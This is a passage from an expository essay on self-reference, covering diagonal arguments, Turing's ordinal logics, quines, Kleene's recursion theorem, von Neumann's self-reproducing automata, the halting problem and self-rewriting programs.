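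A single formula can define the axioms at every stage of an infinite sequence of theories, so nobody has to write the theories out one by one. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) explains how the diagonal lemma supplies this formula, which works by referring to its own code number. Royce similarly described his endless maps with one short plan.

Turing proved that every true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check" is provable at stage ω + 1. These statements include the consistency of every consistent theory whose axioms can be listed mechanically.

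The difficulty is in describing *L*ω. At a finite stage, one can construct the new axiom mechanically from the old theory. At stage ω there are infinitely many axioms, and one must describe them in arithmetic before stating that they are consistent. There are many correct ways to do this, and the resulting consistency statements are not all equivalent.

Suppose a routine lists the axioms of *L*ω one at a time. Before listing each one, it checks another possible counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, and if it ever finds a counterexample, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. Fermat's last theorem is true, so this never happens, and the list contains exactly the usual axioms. But the statement that this list is consistent implies Fermat's last theorem, since a counterexample would have put 0 = 1 on the list. So the theory at stage ω + 1 proves Fermat's last theorem.

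Turing's proof uses a more elaborate version of this device. As Walsh says, it does not depend on the consistency statements from the finite stages. Accepting the last consistency statement requires already knowing that the routine never adds 0 = 1, which means knowing that Fermat's last theorem is true. Turing used the same example and wrote that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value".

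No single description of the stages could reach all these truths. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that such a description would produce a consistent theory with mechanically listable axioms that proves every true statement of this form. The theory would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. There is also no general method for recognising which formulas represent ordinals. Turing argued that such a method could be used to list them all, and anyone with the list could construct a formula for a larger ordinal than any on it.

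Turing conjectured that his axioms would eventually prove every truth of arithmetic. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that this is false for Turing's axioms but true for stronger axioms of the form "for every number *x*, if *F*(*x*) is provable, then *F*(*x*)". Pakhomov and colleagues worked out how many stages this takes. For example, a suitable ordering of length ω + 1 is enough to prove any true statement that begins "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*" and ends with a mechanically checkable condition. Some true statements without the final "for every *z*" cannot be proved with any ordering of length ω or less. In general, each further pair of "for every" and "there is" multiplies the infinite part of the length by ω.

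They regard the existence of such limits as a negative result, because it means the smallest number of stages needed to prove a statement doesn't measure the statement's strength. When logicians use only ordinal notations they consider natural, the number of stages does track strength. But Walsh says this sense of "natural" has no precise definition.

Feferman also found infinite routes through a system of notations, and each route reaches all arithmetical truths by itself. But identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths. An agent that continues past the finite stages therefore gains new theorems only if it already has good reason to trust its description of the infinite stage.

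### When each argument applies

None of the theories in Turing's series contradicts itself, and neither does any of the engineer's files. A regress limits an agent only if the agent has to finish the series. A diagonal contradiction arises without a series, from the assumption that the table already contains the reversed row. One entry in that row would then have to be both yes and no, and more time or memory wouldn't change that.

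The two can occur together, as when someone keeps adding the missing row to a table, but they don't have to. The engineer's file is incomplete even though nobody reverses anything. In Bertrand Russell's puzzle, a village barber shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves, so he would have to shave himself if and only if he doesn't. So no such barber can exist, and the argument doesn't involve a series of larger villages.

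Fixed points also play different roles in the two arguments. A regress can stop if the operation that drives it has a fixed point. If the operation adds a theory's consistency statement to the theory, a fixed point would be a theory that already proves its own consistency, so the addition would change nothing. The second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory meeting the theorem's conditions can be such a fixed point. In a diagonal contradiction, the operation reverses an answer, so it has no fixed point as long as yes and no are the only answers.

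So neither argument supports the claim that "no self-model is complete" without further assumptions. A regress argument works only if the model is part of the agent, installing any model adds something the model doesn't cover, and a complete model would require finishing the series. The second assumption is the doubtful one, because the sentence *D* shows that a finite text can refer to the whole of itself without containing a copy.

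A diagonal argument needs the model to answer every question in some class correctly, with a yes or a no. The class also has to include a question whose correct answer is the opposite of the one the model gives. It includes such a question only if something responds to the model's answer by making it false, as the button-pressing agents did. If no agent had acted on the answers in the table, all four models could have been completely right, with identical rows.

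Gödel's theorems apply to a model only if it is a formal theory that meets their conditions. Such a theory can't prove or disprove certain statements, even if it has an exact description of its own axioms and rules.

*Biological arrow of time* (Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues, 2024) shows how easy it is to overextend the diagonal argument. The paper suggests that some organisms encode large-scale patterns of their own behaviour in their components. It argues that this inevitably creates tension between what the organism can encode and what is possible in its environment, and that major evolutionary transitions resolve the tension with new ways of encoding. The paper presents its main idea as a conjecture. Cantor's theorem guarantees that some pattern is missing from any list, but not that the missing pattern ever occurs or affects survival. For example, the 12 rows missing from the table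 of four agents did no harm until one of them was true.

### Ways to block the argument

One way is to allow more answers than yes and no. Suppose a model may leave a question unanswered, and reversing a missing answer leaves it missing. The missing answer is then a fixed point of the reversal, so the table can contain the reversed row. Programs often behave like this. A program that waits to reverse another program's answer will wait forever if no answer comes.

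Adding a third value, such as "meaningless", doesn't prevent the contradiction if a sentence or an agent can respond to that value. Yanofsky's example is the strong liar, a sentence that is true exactly when it is false or meaningless. The corresponding map turns "true" into "false" and both other values into "true", so it has no fixed point. Similarly, an agent might press the button unless its model answers "yes" within a second.

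If that model outputs "yes", the agent doesn't press the button, and if it outputs "no", the agent does, so either output is wrong. Luo and Xu prove more generally that an evaluator that never gives a wrong answer must leave such a question undecided. If the model gives no answer, the agent presses the button, so the correct answer is "yes". The model has then made no error, but it is incomplete because it doesn't give that answer.

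Probabilities seem to avoid this. If the model predicts that the agent will press the button with probability *p*, and the agent then presses it with probability 1 − *p*, the prediction *p* = ½ is correct. More generally, every continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. This doesn't conflict with Lawvere's theorem, because only continuous maps matter here. Yanofsky notes that in settings with extra structure, the theorem applies only to maps that preserve that structure.

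But suppose an agent presses the button for certain if *p* is below ½ and otherwise doesn't press it. Any *p* below ½ should have been 1, and any other *p* should have been 0, so no answer is correct. Probabilities therefore help only if agents' responses cannot jump like this. Reflective oracles ensure that they cannot by randomising their answers at the threshold.

The logician Dan Willard weakened arithmetic until a consistent theory could prove its own consistency. His self-verifying theories use subtraction and division as basic operations instead of addition and multiplication. They can still express that *z* is the product of *x* and *y*, but they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

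Repeated squaring makes numbers grow much faster than repeated doubling. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while ten squarings give a number with 1,025 binary digits. Gödel's argument uses code numbers for long proofs, so a theory that can't prove that large enough numbers exist can't apply the argument to itself.

One axiom of such a theory states that the theory, including that axiom, is consistent. The diagonal lemma lets us write the same kind of axiom for ordinary arithmetic, but adding it makes the theory inconsistent. Willard proved that his theories stay consistent. Adding their consistency statement to them changes nothing, so they are fixed points of the operation that generates Turing's series.

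Willard's theories can keep the axiom that every two numbers have a sum, but they can then prove their consistency only for restricted kinds of proof, roughly those without intermediate lemmas. To cover ordinary proofs, they must omit that axiom as well. And since the theory's proof of its own consistency just cites an axiom, it gives no new reason to believe that the theory is consistent.

Another option is to prevent copying. In *The No Barber Principle*, Lawrence (2026) looks for rules for what he calls the inaccessible game, a mathematical system meant to run without an outside referee, and wants to exclude any that could get stuck on a question like Russell's. He divides the diagonal argument into five ingredients: a collection of rules, an operation that can apply any rule to any input, codes that represent the rules within the system, the ability to apply a rule to its own code, and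 a reversal.

Applying a rule to its own code uses the code twice, once to select the rule and once as the input. Similarly, *g*(*k*) = α(*f*(*k*, *k*)) uses *k* to select both the row and the column. Lawrence argues that a system with no general copying operation can't use *k* twice like this without some added structure. Moving the altered answers off the diagonal wouldn't avoid the duplication, because *k* would still have to select both.

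Well-developed systems of this sort already exist. In linear logic, a reasoner cannot use an assumption more than once unless it is specially marked. In quantum theory, no process can copy an arbitrary unknown state.

Lawrence describes his arguments as informal and doesn't claim to escape Gödel's limits. The ban on copying applies to the basic rules of his game, and he allows that subsystems within it may behave differently. An ordinary computer is such a subsystem in a quantum world, since it can copy files. So a ban on copying quantum states would not stop an agent from copying a self-model stored as a file and applying the diagonal argument to it.

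## Programs that contain their own description

Gödel's sentence *D* contains a rule for calculating its own code number, not the number itself. A program can print its own complete text in much the same way, though the obvious method fails.

In the programming language Python, `print(7)` displays the number 7 but not the command around it. Putting that command in quotation marks inside another gives `print('print(7)')`, which displays `print(7)` but not the outer command or its quotation marks. A third command, made the same way, displays the second in full but not itself. The second command has 17 characters and displays 8, and the third has 26 and displays 17, so both outputs are 9 characters short, just as the engineer's file was always 1,020 lines short. Realpe-Gómez (2020), in *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics*, compares this failure to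 explaining an observer by adding another observer.

### A program that prints itself

The following line of Python is a quine:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The program has 41 characters and two instructions, separated by a semicolon. The first instruction stores the 21 characters between the outer quotation marks under the name `c`. The second prints the result of `c % c`. In Python, a percent sign between a text and a value fills the blank in the text with the value. Here the blank is `%r`, which inserts the value in quotation marks, and `%%` produces an ordinary percent sign.

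1. Python starts with the stored text, `c = %r; print(c %% c)`.
2. It replaces the blank with the same text in quotation marks, which gives `c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c %% c)`. It does not look for further blanks inside the inserted text.
3. It turns the last `%%` into `%`, and the result is the original line.

The lengths agree too. Taking the 2-character blank out of 21 characters, inserting 23 and dropping one percent sign leaves 41. (Python also prints a line break, so a file containing the program must end with one to match exactly.)

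The program uses one string twice, as a template for the whole line and as the data that fills the blank in that template. The 21 characters include a mark showing where the copy of the string goes, but not the copy itself.

Quines are named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. His version of the liar paradox, which Yanofsky quotes, consists of the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" preceded by the same phrase in quotation marks. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) builds a quine on the same plan, by printing a piece of source text followed by the same text quoted in brackets.

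*Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) describes self-printing programs as two sub-programs that essentially print each other. If each stored the other's full text, each would have to be longer than the other. In the Python line, only the first half stores the second, and the second half rebuilds the first by putting `c` in quotation marks. The paper also predicts that the brain's sense of self depends on two subsystems that observe each other, and suggests the two hemispheres as a possible example. Self-printing programs give little support for this, because the division they require is between a stored text and a routine that uses it.

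### Repairing the engineer's file

The engineer can use the same method for her 1,000-line agent. She rewrites the 20-line reader so that it copies out the file's contents twice, first as program lines and then as the contents of a file. If the new reader is still 20 lines long, the file contains only those 20 lines and the 1,000 original lines, with no description of the file itself.

The agent now has 1,000 + 20 + 1,020 = 2,040 lines. The reader produces the 1,020 program lines followed by the 1,020 file lines, which together are the agent's complete text. These lengths satisfy the earlier equation for a description half as long as the agent. The description can be this short because the agent's text is the same 1,020 lines twice.

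The reader creates no further problem, because the engineer finishes it before she fills the file. Filling the file changes none of the 1,020 lines it describes. If she installs the description and then describes the resulting agent, she gets the same description, so the description is a fixed point.

She still has to make every later change in both the program and the file. If she corrects only the file, they no longer match, but any new agent built from the description will have the correction in both places.

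### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann arrived at this arrangement in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. Organisms reproduce without becoming simpler, but a machine that builds another seems to need both a complete description of the product and equipment for following that description. This would make it more complicated than whatever it builds, so each generation would be simpler than the last.

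In his September 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann imagined a reservoir of about a dozen kinds of elementary parts. A constructor, *A*, builds any automaton from these parts when given the instructions, which form a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. A copier, *B*, duplicates any such tape, and a controller, *C*, operates the other two.

Let *D* be the combination of *A*, *B* and *C*, and suppose it has a tape that describes *D*. The controller first has the constructor follow the tape to build a second *D*, with an empty place for a tape. It then has the copier duplicate the tape, inserts the duplicate and releases the new machine. The new machine and its tape are identical to the originals.

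The tape describes the place where a tape goes but not the tape's contents. If the constructor had to build the new tape from a description, the tape would have to contain a description of itself. The copier makes this unnecessary by duplicating the marks on a tape without interpreting them. Von Neumann said that "no vicious circle is involved", since *D* exists before anyone attaches its description, and attaching the description doesn't modify *D*.

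Von Neumann changed the order of the steps of self-reproduction in his 1949 lectures, which Arthur Burks edited for publication after von Neumann's death. In that version, the copier uses up the original tape to make two new ones, the constructor uses up one while building, and the offspring gets the other. The parent is left without a tape unless the copier makes three.

If the tape also describes an extra machine *F*, the automaton builds *F* as well as copying itself. An accidental change to the description of *F* alters *F* in every later generation, while damage to the description of *D* usually stops reproduction. Von Neumann compared the tape to a gene, though he thought natural genes probably contain only general cues. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's similar point that the genetic text contains "only a description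 of the executive function, not the function itself".

### Kleene's recursion theorem

A quine prints its own text and then stops. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 covers everything else a program might do with its text, such as measuring it, searching it or comparing it with another. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) restates the theorem and its proof in terms of programming languages.

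Write *p*(*q*, *d*) for the result of running program *p* on two inputs, *q* and *d*. The first input will be the text of a program, and the second can be any data. The theorem states that for every such *p* there is a program *p*\* with only one input, such that for every *d*

*p*\*(*d*) = *p*(*p*\*, *d*).

So *p*\* does whatever *p* would do if given the text of *p*\*. If one computation never produces a result, neither does the other.

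The proof needs a program called a specialiser. Given a two-input program *p* and a value *v* for its first input, the specialiser writes a one-input program, spec(*p*, *v*), with that value built in. It only edits the text of *p*, deleting the first input from the list of inputs and adding a line that sets that input to *v*. Running spec(*p*, *v*) on an input *d* gives *p*(*v*, *d*).

The first step is to write a two-input program *r* that takes a program *q* and data *d*, computes spec(*q*, *q*), and runs *p* on the result and *d*:

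*r*(*q*, *d*) = *p*(spec(*q*, *q*), *d*).

The program spec(*q*, *q*) is *q* with its own text built in as its first input. This is the same operation as substituting a formula's code number for the formula's own free variable.

The second step is to let *p*\* be spec(*r*, *r*). Then

*p*\*(*d*) = *r*(*r*, *d*) = *p*(spec(*r*, *r*), *d*) = *p*(*p*\*, *d*).

The first equality holds because *p*\* is *r* with the text of *r* built in. The second is the definition of *r* with *r* in place of *q*. The third holds because spec(*r*, *r*) is *p*\*, which completes the proof.

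The finished program, *p*\*, begins with a stored copy of the text of *r*. The access routine then specialises *r* to its own text, which produces the text of *p*\*, and the instructions of *p* use that text. The stored text describes both the access routine and the instructions of *p*, because together they make up the working part of *r*. It leaves out only the stored copy itself, which the access routine supplies by inserting *r* into *r*.

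The description includes the access routine because the first step adds the routine to *r* before the second step stores the text of *r*. In her original series, the engineer stored a text first and then added a reader that the text did not include.

Jones constructs the routine in a language without tests or loops, so a program can obtain its own text in a fixed number of steps. This assumes that several variables can share one stored copy of a long text.

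If *p* ignores *d* and outputs *q*, then *p*\* is a quine. If *p* outputs 1 when *d* equals *q* and 0 otherwise, then *p*\* recognises its own text. The earlier version of the theorem, about transforming programs, follows if *p* applies the transformation to *q* and runs the result on *d*, because *p*\* then gives the same outputs as its own transformed version.

Jones also uses the theorem to compute factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Here *p* outputs 1 if *d* is 0, and otherwise runs *q* on *d* − 1 and multiplies the result by *d*. No instruction in *p* refers to *p*, but *p*\* runs its own text on smaller and smaller numbers until it reaches 0. Defining a function in terms of its own values is called recursion, which explains the theorem's name.

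### What the description leaves out

These descriptions cover the program's whole text, including the access routine, but not its present state. Once *p*\* has rebuilt its text, one of its variables holds that text. The text contains the instruction that fills the variable, but doesn't indicate whether that instruction has run yet. The description stays correct throughout the run only because the code doesn't change.

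Von Neumann's automaton has the same limit. Its universal constructor reads descriptions of quiescent automata, meaning automata at rest (Pesavento, 1995, *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*), so the offspring has its parent's structure and tape but doesn't continue from the point its parent had reached. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a criticism that von Neumann only implied the restriction to quiescent automata.

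The description also depends on an outside interpreter to carry out its instructions. Without Python's rules for `%r`, the quine is just a row of 41 symbols. A programmer could include the interpreter in the program and in its stored description, but the enlarged program would still need a processor to run it. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a program that includes more of its supporting system can change more of that system, but also has more to describe and duplicate.

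An interpreter can also make the stored copy unnecessary. *Fixed point theorem and aperiodic tilings* (2010) describes a hypothetical machine that keeps its program on a separate, read-only layer of the tape, where the program can read it at any time. Jones describes a language with a special constant whose value is the text of the program being executed. The interpreter needs that text anyway, so providing it takes almost no extra work.

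The designers of that language added the constant for speed. Their first implementation of Kleene's construction took exponential time to compute factorials, because the program ran an interpreter that interpreted itself, with one more level for each multiplication. The constant, together with an instruction that passed programs straight to the existing interpreter, reduced this to linear time.

A program that has its own complete code still cannot, in general, work out how that code will behave. Yanofsky treats this result, Rice's theorem, as an application of the recursion theorem. Suppose a program called Decide could determine, for any program, whether it ever prints the word "stop". Let *p* be a program that takes another program *q* as input and runs Decide on it, then prints "stop" if the answer is no and finishes without printing anything if the answer is yes. The recursion theorem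 gives a program *p*\* that does what *p* does when *q* is *p*\* itself. If Decide answers yes for *p*\*, then *p*\* never prints "stop", and if Decide answers no, *p*\* prints it. Either answer is wrong, so Decide can't exist.

The same argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The best-known example is whether a program ever finishes. No method can decide such a property for every program, but many programs are easy to predict. For example, three short steps were enough to work out everything the Python quine prints.

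### Whether an agent can check its own description

One objection to quined descriptions is that an agent can't tell whether its own is correct. Suppose a fault changes line 300 of the engineer's 2,040-line agent but leaves the file and the code that reads it unchanged. That code will produce the same text as before, so if a check that uses only this text confirmed the description before the fault, it will still confirm it afterwards, when the description is false.

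The self-recognising program doesn't answer the objection, even though it outputs 1 for its own text and 0 for every other. It works by comparing its input with a text rebuilt from its own stored copy, so it can test a description from somebody else but not the stored copy itself. Comparing two stored copies would let an agent detect a change in one of them, but not an identical change to both.

To detect the fault in line 300, the agent would need a separate reading of the lines it is actually running. An interpreter can provide one, but then the agent has to trust the interpreter. The recursion theorem still holds, because it concerns programs that run exactly as written. For a real agent, which may suffer faults or tampering, the guarantee depends on its builder and hardware.

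In *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, Calude, Campbell, Svozil and colleagues (2008) distinguish two ways a system can get a description of itself, an idea they credit to von Neumann. An outside agent can give the system a "passive" description, which a finite system can contain as one of its parts and use to simulate itself. The system would have to obtain an "active" description by inspecting itself, and they argue that in general it can't.

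One of the two reasons they give is computational complementarity, in which answering one question about a machine prevents anyone from answering another. For example, a machine might have four internal configurations and two buttons. The first button shows whether the machine is in configuration 1 or 2 rather than 3 or 4, and the second shows whether it is in 1 or 3 rather than 2 or 4. Together the answers would identify the configuration, but pressing either button resets the machine to configuration 1.

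The other reason is that no general method can find the rule behind a machine's behaviour, because infinitely many programs are compatible with any finite record of outputs. A machine that has produced 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 may be doubling each time, or it may be counting the regions formed inside a circle by joining 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on it with straight lines, in which case the next number can be 31.

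Both reasons apply to an agent that has to infer its code from its behaviour or that disturbs whatever it examines. Neither prevents a computer from reading a program stored in its own memory, because copying a bit leaves the bit unchanged. The claim therefore holds for self-inspection in general, but not for the computers that run most programs.

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, before settling on a tape, von Neumann considered a machine that would search any object, list its parts and connections, and build a copy from the list. He noted that this would be close to self-reproduction, since the machine could be given itself to copy. His objection in the lectures was mainly practical. An automaton's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to track which ones the machine has already listed, whereas a chain is easy to copy from end to end.

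### Programs that rewrite themselves

The programs discussed so far do not change their own code. In their July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues study programs that use their own text to produce a successor. Such a program reads its text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the simulation and outputs the text of the program that runs next.

Each program consists of a body and a stored description of that body. The body has a kernel that reads and simulates, a block of settings that includes the rules for scoring and modifying, and a payload that can hold any data.

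The main theorem is that a finite series of rewrites can turn any program of this kind into any chosen code. Every program in the series except possibly the last has the same structure and a description that matches its current body. The proof uses a modification rule that replaces the payload with the next string in a list of all possible strings, shortest first, and then writes a new description. The payload eventually becomes the chosen code, and a final rewrite uses a rule that outputs that code.

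This route could take about two million rewrites to reach a target of only 20 binary digits from an empty payload. It is longer than necessary, because a rule that outputs the target could do so in the first step, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for changes to the kernel. Longer routes have the advantage of keeping the program working along the way. For example, it can replace its kernel in three rewrites by copying the new kernel into the payload as inactive data, changing the setting that determines where execution starts, and then overwriting the old kernel.

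Despite its wording, the theorem shows which rewrites this structure allows, not which ones a particular program will make. The proof uses whatever modification rule each step requires, but an actual program comes with a rule already in its settings. If that rule leaves the text unchanged, the program will never become anything else.

The same problem weakens their conclusion about safety. They argue that because every part of the text can change by some route, only something outside the program can guarantee a safety rule written in the code. But if a program's modification rule never alters the safety rule or itself, both will survive every rewrite unless something outside interferes.

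The theorem shows that a description can keep up with changing code. Each rewrite produces the new description from the new body, so nobody has to make each correction twice. Zhang and colleagues point out that they need the recursion theorem only to obtain the first program. After that, ordinary text editing is enough.

A converse argument starts with a finite system that gets none of its own text from outside and can compute any requested change to any part of itself. One possible request is to change nothing, so the system must be able to output its complete text. It can't contain a literal copy of that text as a smaller part, so it must contain a description of the text and machinery to expand that description. The argument doesn't apply to a system that can get its text from its interpreter.

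These results are about programs with a precisely defined structure. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI systems need this structure to keep improving themselves without human help, and they judge that current language models lack it. They base that judgement on how the models are built, not on Kleene's theorem. They also review experiments on whether models can report on themselves or predict their own behaviour, but state that the review doesn't test the formal results.

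An agent based on a language model has two main parts: the ordinary code that calls the model, and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The recursion theorem applies directly to the code. One system, the Gödel Agent, rewrites this code but leaves the model unchanged. Some researchers argue that any self-description of the weights could only be approximate, because weights are numerical rather than symbolic, and that the errors would grow with each round. This seems mistaken for digital computers, which store every weight as a fixed string of bits and can copy it exactly.

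Their point about access is stronger, because a model's weights take up far more space than its context window (the amount of text it can process at once), and there is no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights. The surrounding program could therefore store and copy an exact description of the model much too large for the model to read at once.

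## Running one's own description

A program that has its own text can also run it, but the run may never end. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program obtain its text in a fixed number of steps. If the program then runs that text on the input it was given, the simulated program also obtains its text and runs it on the same input, and so on, so none of them ever finishes. Jones's factorial program also ran its own text, but on a smaller number each time, so it reached 0 and stopped.

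### Turing's machine that reaches its own number

Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers*, contains an example of an endless run. His machines are meant to print the binary digits of a number forever. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits and circular if it prints only finitely many. He called a machine's code number its description number. Turing asked whether a machine, here called the tester, could take any description number and determine whether it belongs to a circle-free machine.

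If the tester exists, an engineer can build it into a larger machine, *H*, which goes through the whole numbers in order and applies the tester to each. If the number doesn't belong to a circle-free machine, *H* goes on to the next. If it does, *H* adds one to its count of circle-free machines, simulates that machine until it has printed as many digits as the count, and copies the last of these digits into its own output. *H* therefore prints the first digit of the first circle-free machine, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal.

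Each stage of this work seems to end, because the tester always returns an answer and a circle-free machine always reaches the digit that *H* needs. There are infinitely many circle-free machines, so *H* should print infinitely many digits and therefore be circle-free too.

But *H* has a description number of its own, *K*. Suppose *H* has found seven circle-free machines, and so printed seven digits, by the time it reaches *K*. If the tester classifies *K* as circle-free, *H* must print the eighth digit of its own output, so it simulates itself from the beginning. The simulated *H* prints the same seven digits, reaches *K*, and starts another simulation of *H*. The simulations nest without end, so *H* never prints an eighth digit and the classification is wrong. If the tester classifies *K* as circular, *H* skips *K* and goes on printing digits forever, so that classification is wrong as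 well. The tester therefore can't exist.

Turing knew a shorter proof, in which the machine prints the opposite of each diagonal digit. He considered it sound but thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". In the proof he preferred, *H* copies each diagonal digit unchanged. Its eighth digit therefore only has to equal itself. Both 0 and 1 meet that condition, since both are fixed points of copying, but *H*'s method finds neither. With the recursion theorem, a programmer could build a variant that recognises its own number and prints 0 there, which would be correct. The tester would still be impossible, because anyone who had it could build *H* without the exception.

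### From printing to halting

Many textbooks credit Turing with proving that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) points out that Turing's 1936 paper contains neither this theorem nor the word "halt". Kleene described the problem and gave the familiar proof in 1952, and Martin Davis gave the problem its name in 1958.

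The familiar proof that no program can test whether every program halts reverses an answer, like the argument against the program Decide. If such a tester existed, a program *q* could use it to find out whether any given program halts on its own text, then run forever if it does and halt if it doesn't. Given its own text, *q* would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction, so the tester can't exist.

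Turing's theorem about circle-free machines doesn't immediately give this result, because it concerns a harder problem. If a program halts, a long enough run will show it, but no finite run can show that a machine is circle-free, meaning that it prints infinitely many digits. Even someone who could always tell whether a program halts could not always tell whether a machine is circle-free.

Hamkins and Nenu show that a small change to Turing's argument is enough. *H* only has to determine whether a machine will print the one digit that *H* must copy, and a halting tester could determine this. For example, to find out whether a machine prints at least eight digits, one can write a program that runs the machine until the eighth digit appears and then halts, and test whether that program halts.

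Hamkins and Nenu reverse the diagonal digits, but the change also works in Turing's preferred version. Suppose the modified *H* has printed seven digits when it reaches its own number. The tester must determine whether *H* prints an eighth. If the verdict is yes, *H* simulates itself to find that digit and never prints it. If the verdict is no, *H* moves on to other machines and eventually prints an eighth digit. Both verdicts are wrong, so there is no halting tester.

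Turing came closest to the halting problem when he proved that no machine can decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0. The two problems are almost identical, since a programmer can make a program print a special symbol just before it halts. Suppose a tester could decide whether a machine ever prints a 0. Given a machine *M*, Turing considered a version that prints another symbol in place of *M*'s first 0, a version that does so for the first two 0s, and so on. A machine *G* applies the tester to each version in turn and prints a 0 only if it finds a version that never prints one, which happens only if *M* prints finitely many 0s.

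Running *G* might take forever, so Turing applied the tester to *G*'s description instead. If *G* never prints a 0, then *M* prints infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s. Together, the two answers would show whether *M* is circle-free, which no machine can determine in general.

### Self-simulation and self-reproduction

In *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, Sayama compares Turing's endless simulation with von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton. He uses a simpler machine, which tests whether a program halts on its own text by working out what the program does. Given its own text, the machine must work out what it does when given its own text, and so on. Replacing "compute the behaviour" with "construct the structure" gives the same form as von Neumann's scheme, in which an automaton with its tape produces another automaton with its tape. Von Neumann's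 controller attaches a copy of the tape to each new automaton, much as the test gives each program its own text.

Sayama contrasts both processes with quines, whose printed text does nothing. A new automaton starts building once it is complete, and a simulated machine starts simulating. Descriptions of the simulating machine pile up on its tape, each represented less directly than the last. Because the tape's contents keep growing, the machine never returns to an earlier complete configuration. This matters because, as Hamkins and Nenu note, a program in an exactly repeating loop is easy to detect. The difficult cases are programs that run forever without repeating.

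Sayama suggests that a reproducing organism embodies a never-ending attempt to solve the halting problem for itself. Reproduction and self-simulation do follow the same pattern, but only reproduction finishes each step. A parent automaton completes its offspring before the offspring builds anything, so every generation is a complete machine, and the series is more like counting through the natural numbers. Each simulating machine waits for a result from the one inside it, so none of them completes its task, like the routine that had to call itself before it could write its first line.

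Sayama also argues that this endless series explains why the halting problem is undecidable. That seems too strong, because the series shows only why a tester can't rely on running the program to see what happens. A tester might use another method, just as we can tell that `print(7)` halts without running it. Turing's proof lets the tester use any method, because *H* does the simulating.

### The cost of a finite simulation

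An agent with limited time can still run the first part of such a series. Suppose it takes the agent ten steps to simulate one, and it has a million steps. It can then simulate the first 100,000 steps of its own run. The simulated agent uses those steps to simulate its first 10,000, and the simulations inside that one cover 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The nesting ends six levels down, with an agent that takes a single step. If simulating a step took five steps instead of ten, there would be only two more levels.

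The agent's simulation of itself also falls further behind as it runs. After 100,000 steps, the simulation has reached step 10,000. After a million, it has reached step 100,000, so the gap has grown from 90,000 steps to 900,000. The simulation only replays the agent's past, and even that requires a record of the inputs the agent received at the time. Keeping a log of what it did would have taken the agent much less computation.

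It is sometimes possible to predict what a program will do without simulating it. If a variable increases by 3 at every step, one multiplication gives its value a billion steps ahead. But no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a test could determine, in at most 999,000 steps, whether any given program halts within a million steps. A program could apply this test to its own text, then loop forever if the answer is yes and halt if it is no. As long as the program's other instructions take fewer than 1,000 steps, the answer is wrong either way. A test that works for every program must therefore sometimes take nearly as long as the run it predicts.

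In *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, Sung (2026) argues that a machine needs at least *T* + 1 steps to find out whether another, arbitrary machine halts within *T* steps, because it has to follow that machine through *T* steps and then take at least one more to output the verdict. Sung concludes that a machine limited to *T* steps can't certify its own halting within *T*.

Sung then describes a series of certificates for a machine *M*. Stage 1 certifies whether *M* has halted at step 0, before it does anything. Stage 2 also covers step 1, and stage *n* covers every step up to *n* − 1. Each step is marked 0 for "not halted yet" or 1 for "halted". If *M* halts at step 3, then stage 3 is 0, 0, 0, stage 4 is 0, 0, 0, 1, and stage 5 is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Each stage takes longer than the one before, because *M* has to make another move before anyone can record it.

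Extending a finite record always adds an entry, so no finite record is a fixed point. The infinite record that contains all the stages is a fixed point because it already has an entry for every step. Sung describes this limit as an unbounded computation. If *M* halts, a 1 appears at some finite stage. If *M* never halts, every stage adds another 0, and no stage rules out a later 1. A machine can therefore confirm by observation that a program halts, but not that it never will.

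This is a neat way to set out the halting problem, but it proves less about self-certification than Sung suggests. In arguing for *T* + 1 steps, Sung assumes that no fact about the observed machine could shorten the work, because the machine is arbitrary. Sung then applies the result to one particular machine, which may have features that do shorten it. For example, a machine that prints "I halt within ten steps" and immediately stops has printed a true statement about itself without simulating anything. A bound close to Sung's does hold for a test that must work for every program, as the million-step example shows.

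The series also does not quite amount to a regress of self-certification. In Turing's ordinal logics each new axiom is about the previous theory, but Sung's stages are all about the same run of the same machine *M*, so no stage has to describe the one before it. Anyone can work out any single entry in the infinite record by running *M* for that many steps, but it may be impossible to determine whether the record contains a 1 anywhere.

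### Smith's requirements for reflection

An agent can change any part of a simulation of itself without changing itself. Brian Cantwell Smith wanted programs that could examine and alter the process running them. He worked out the theory in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (Smith, 1982) and built a programming language, 3-Lisp, to put it into practice.

In a shorter paper, *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Smith set out what such a system needs. It must contain an account of itself, and the two must be causally connected in both directions, so that events in the system show up in the account and changes to the account alter the system. Without that connection, he wrote, the account would be as useless as the words of a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without noticing that they apply to him. The system also needs a vantage point far enough away to have itself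 in view but close enough to make out the important details.

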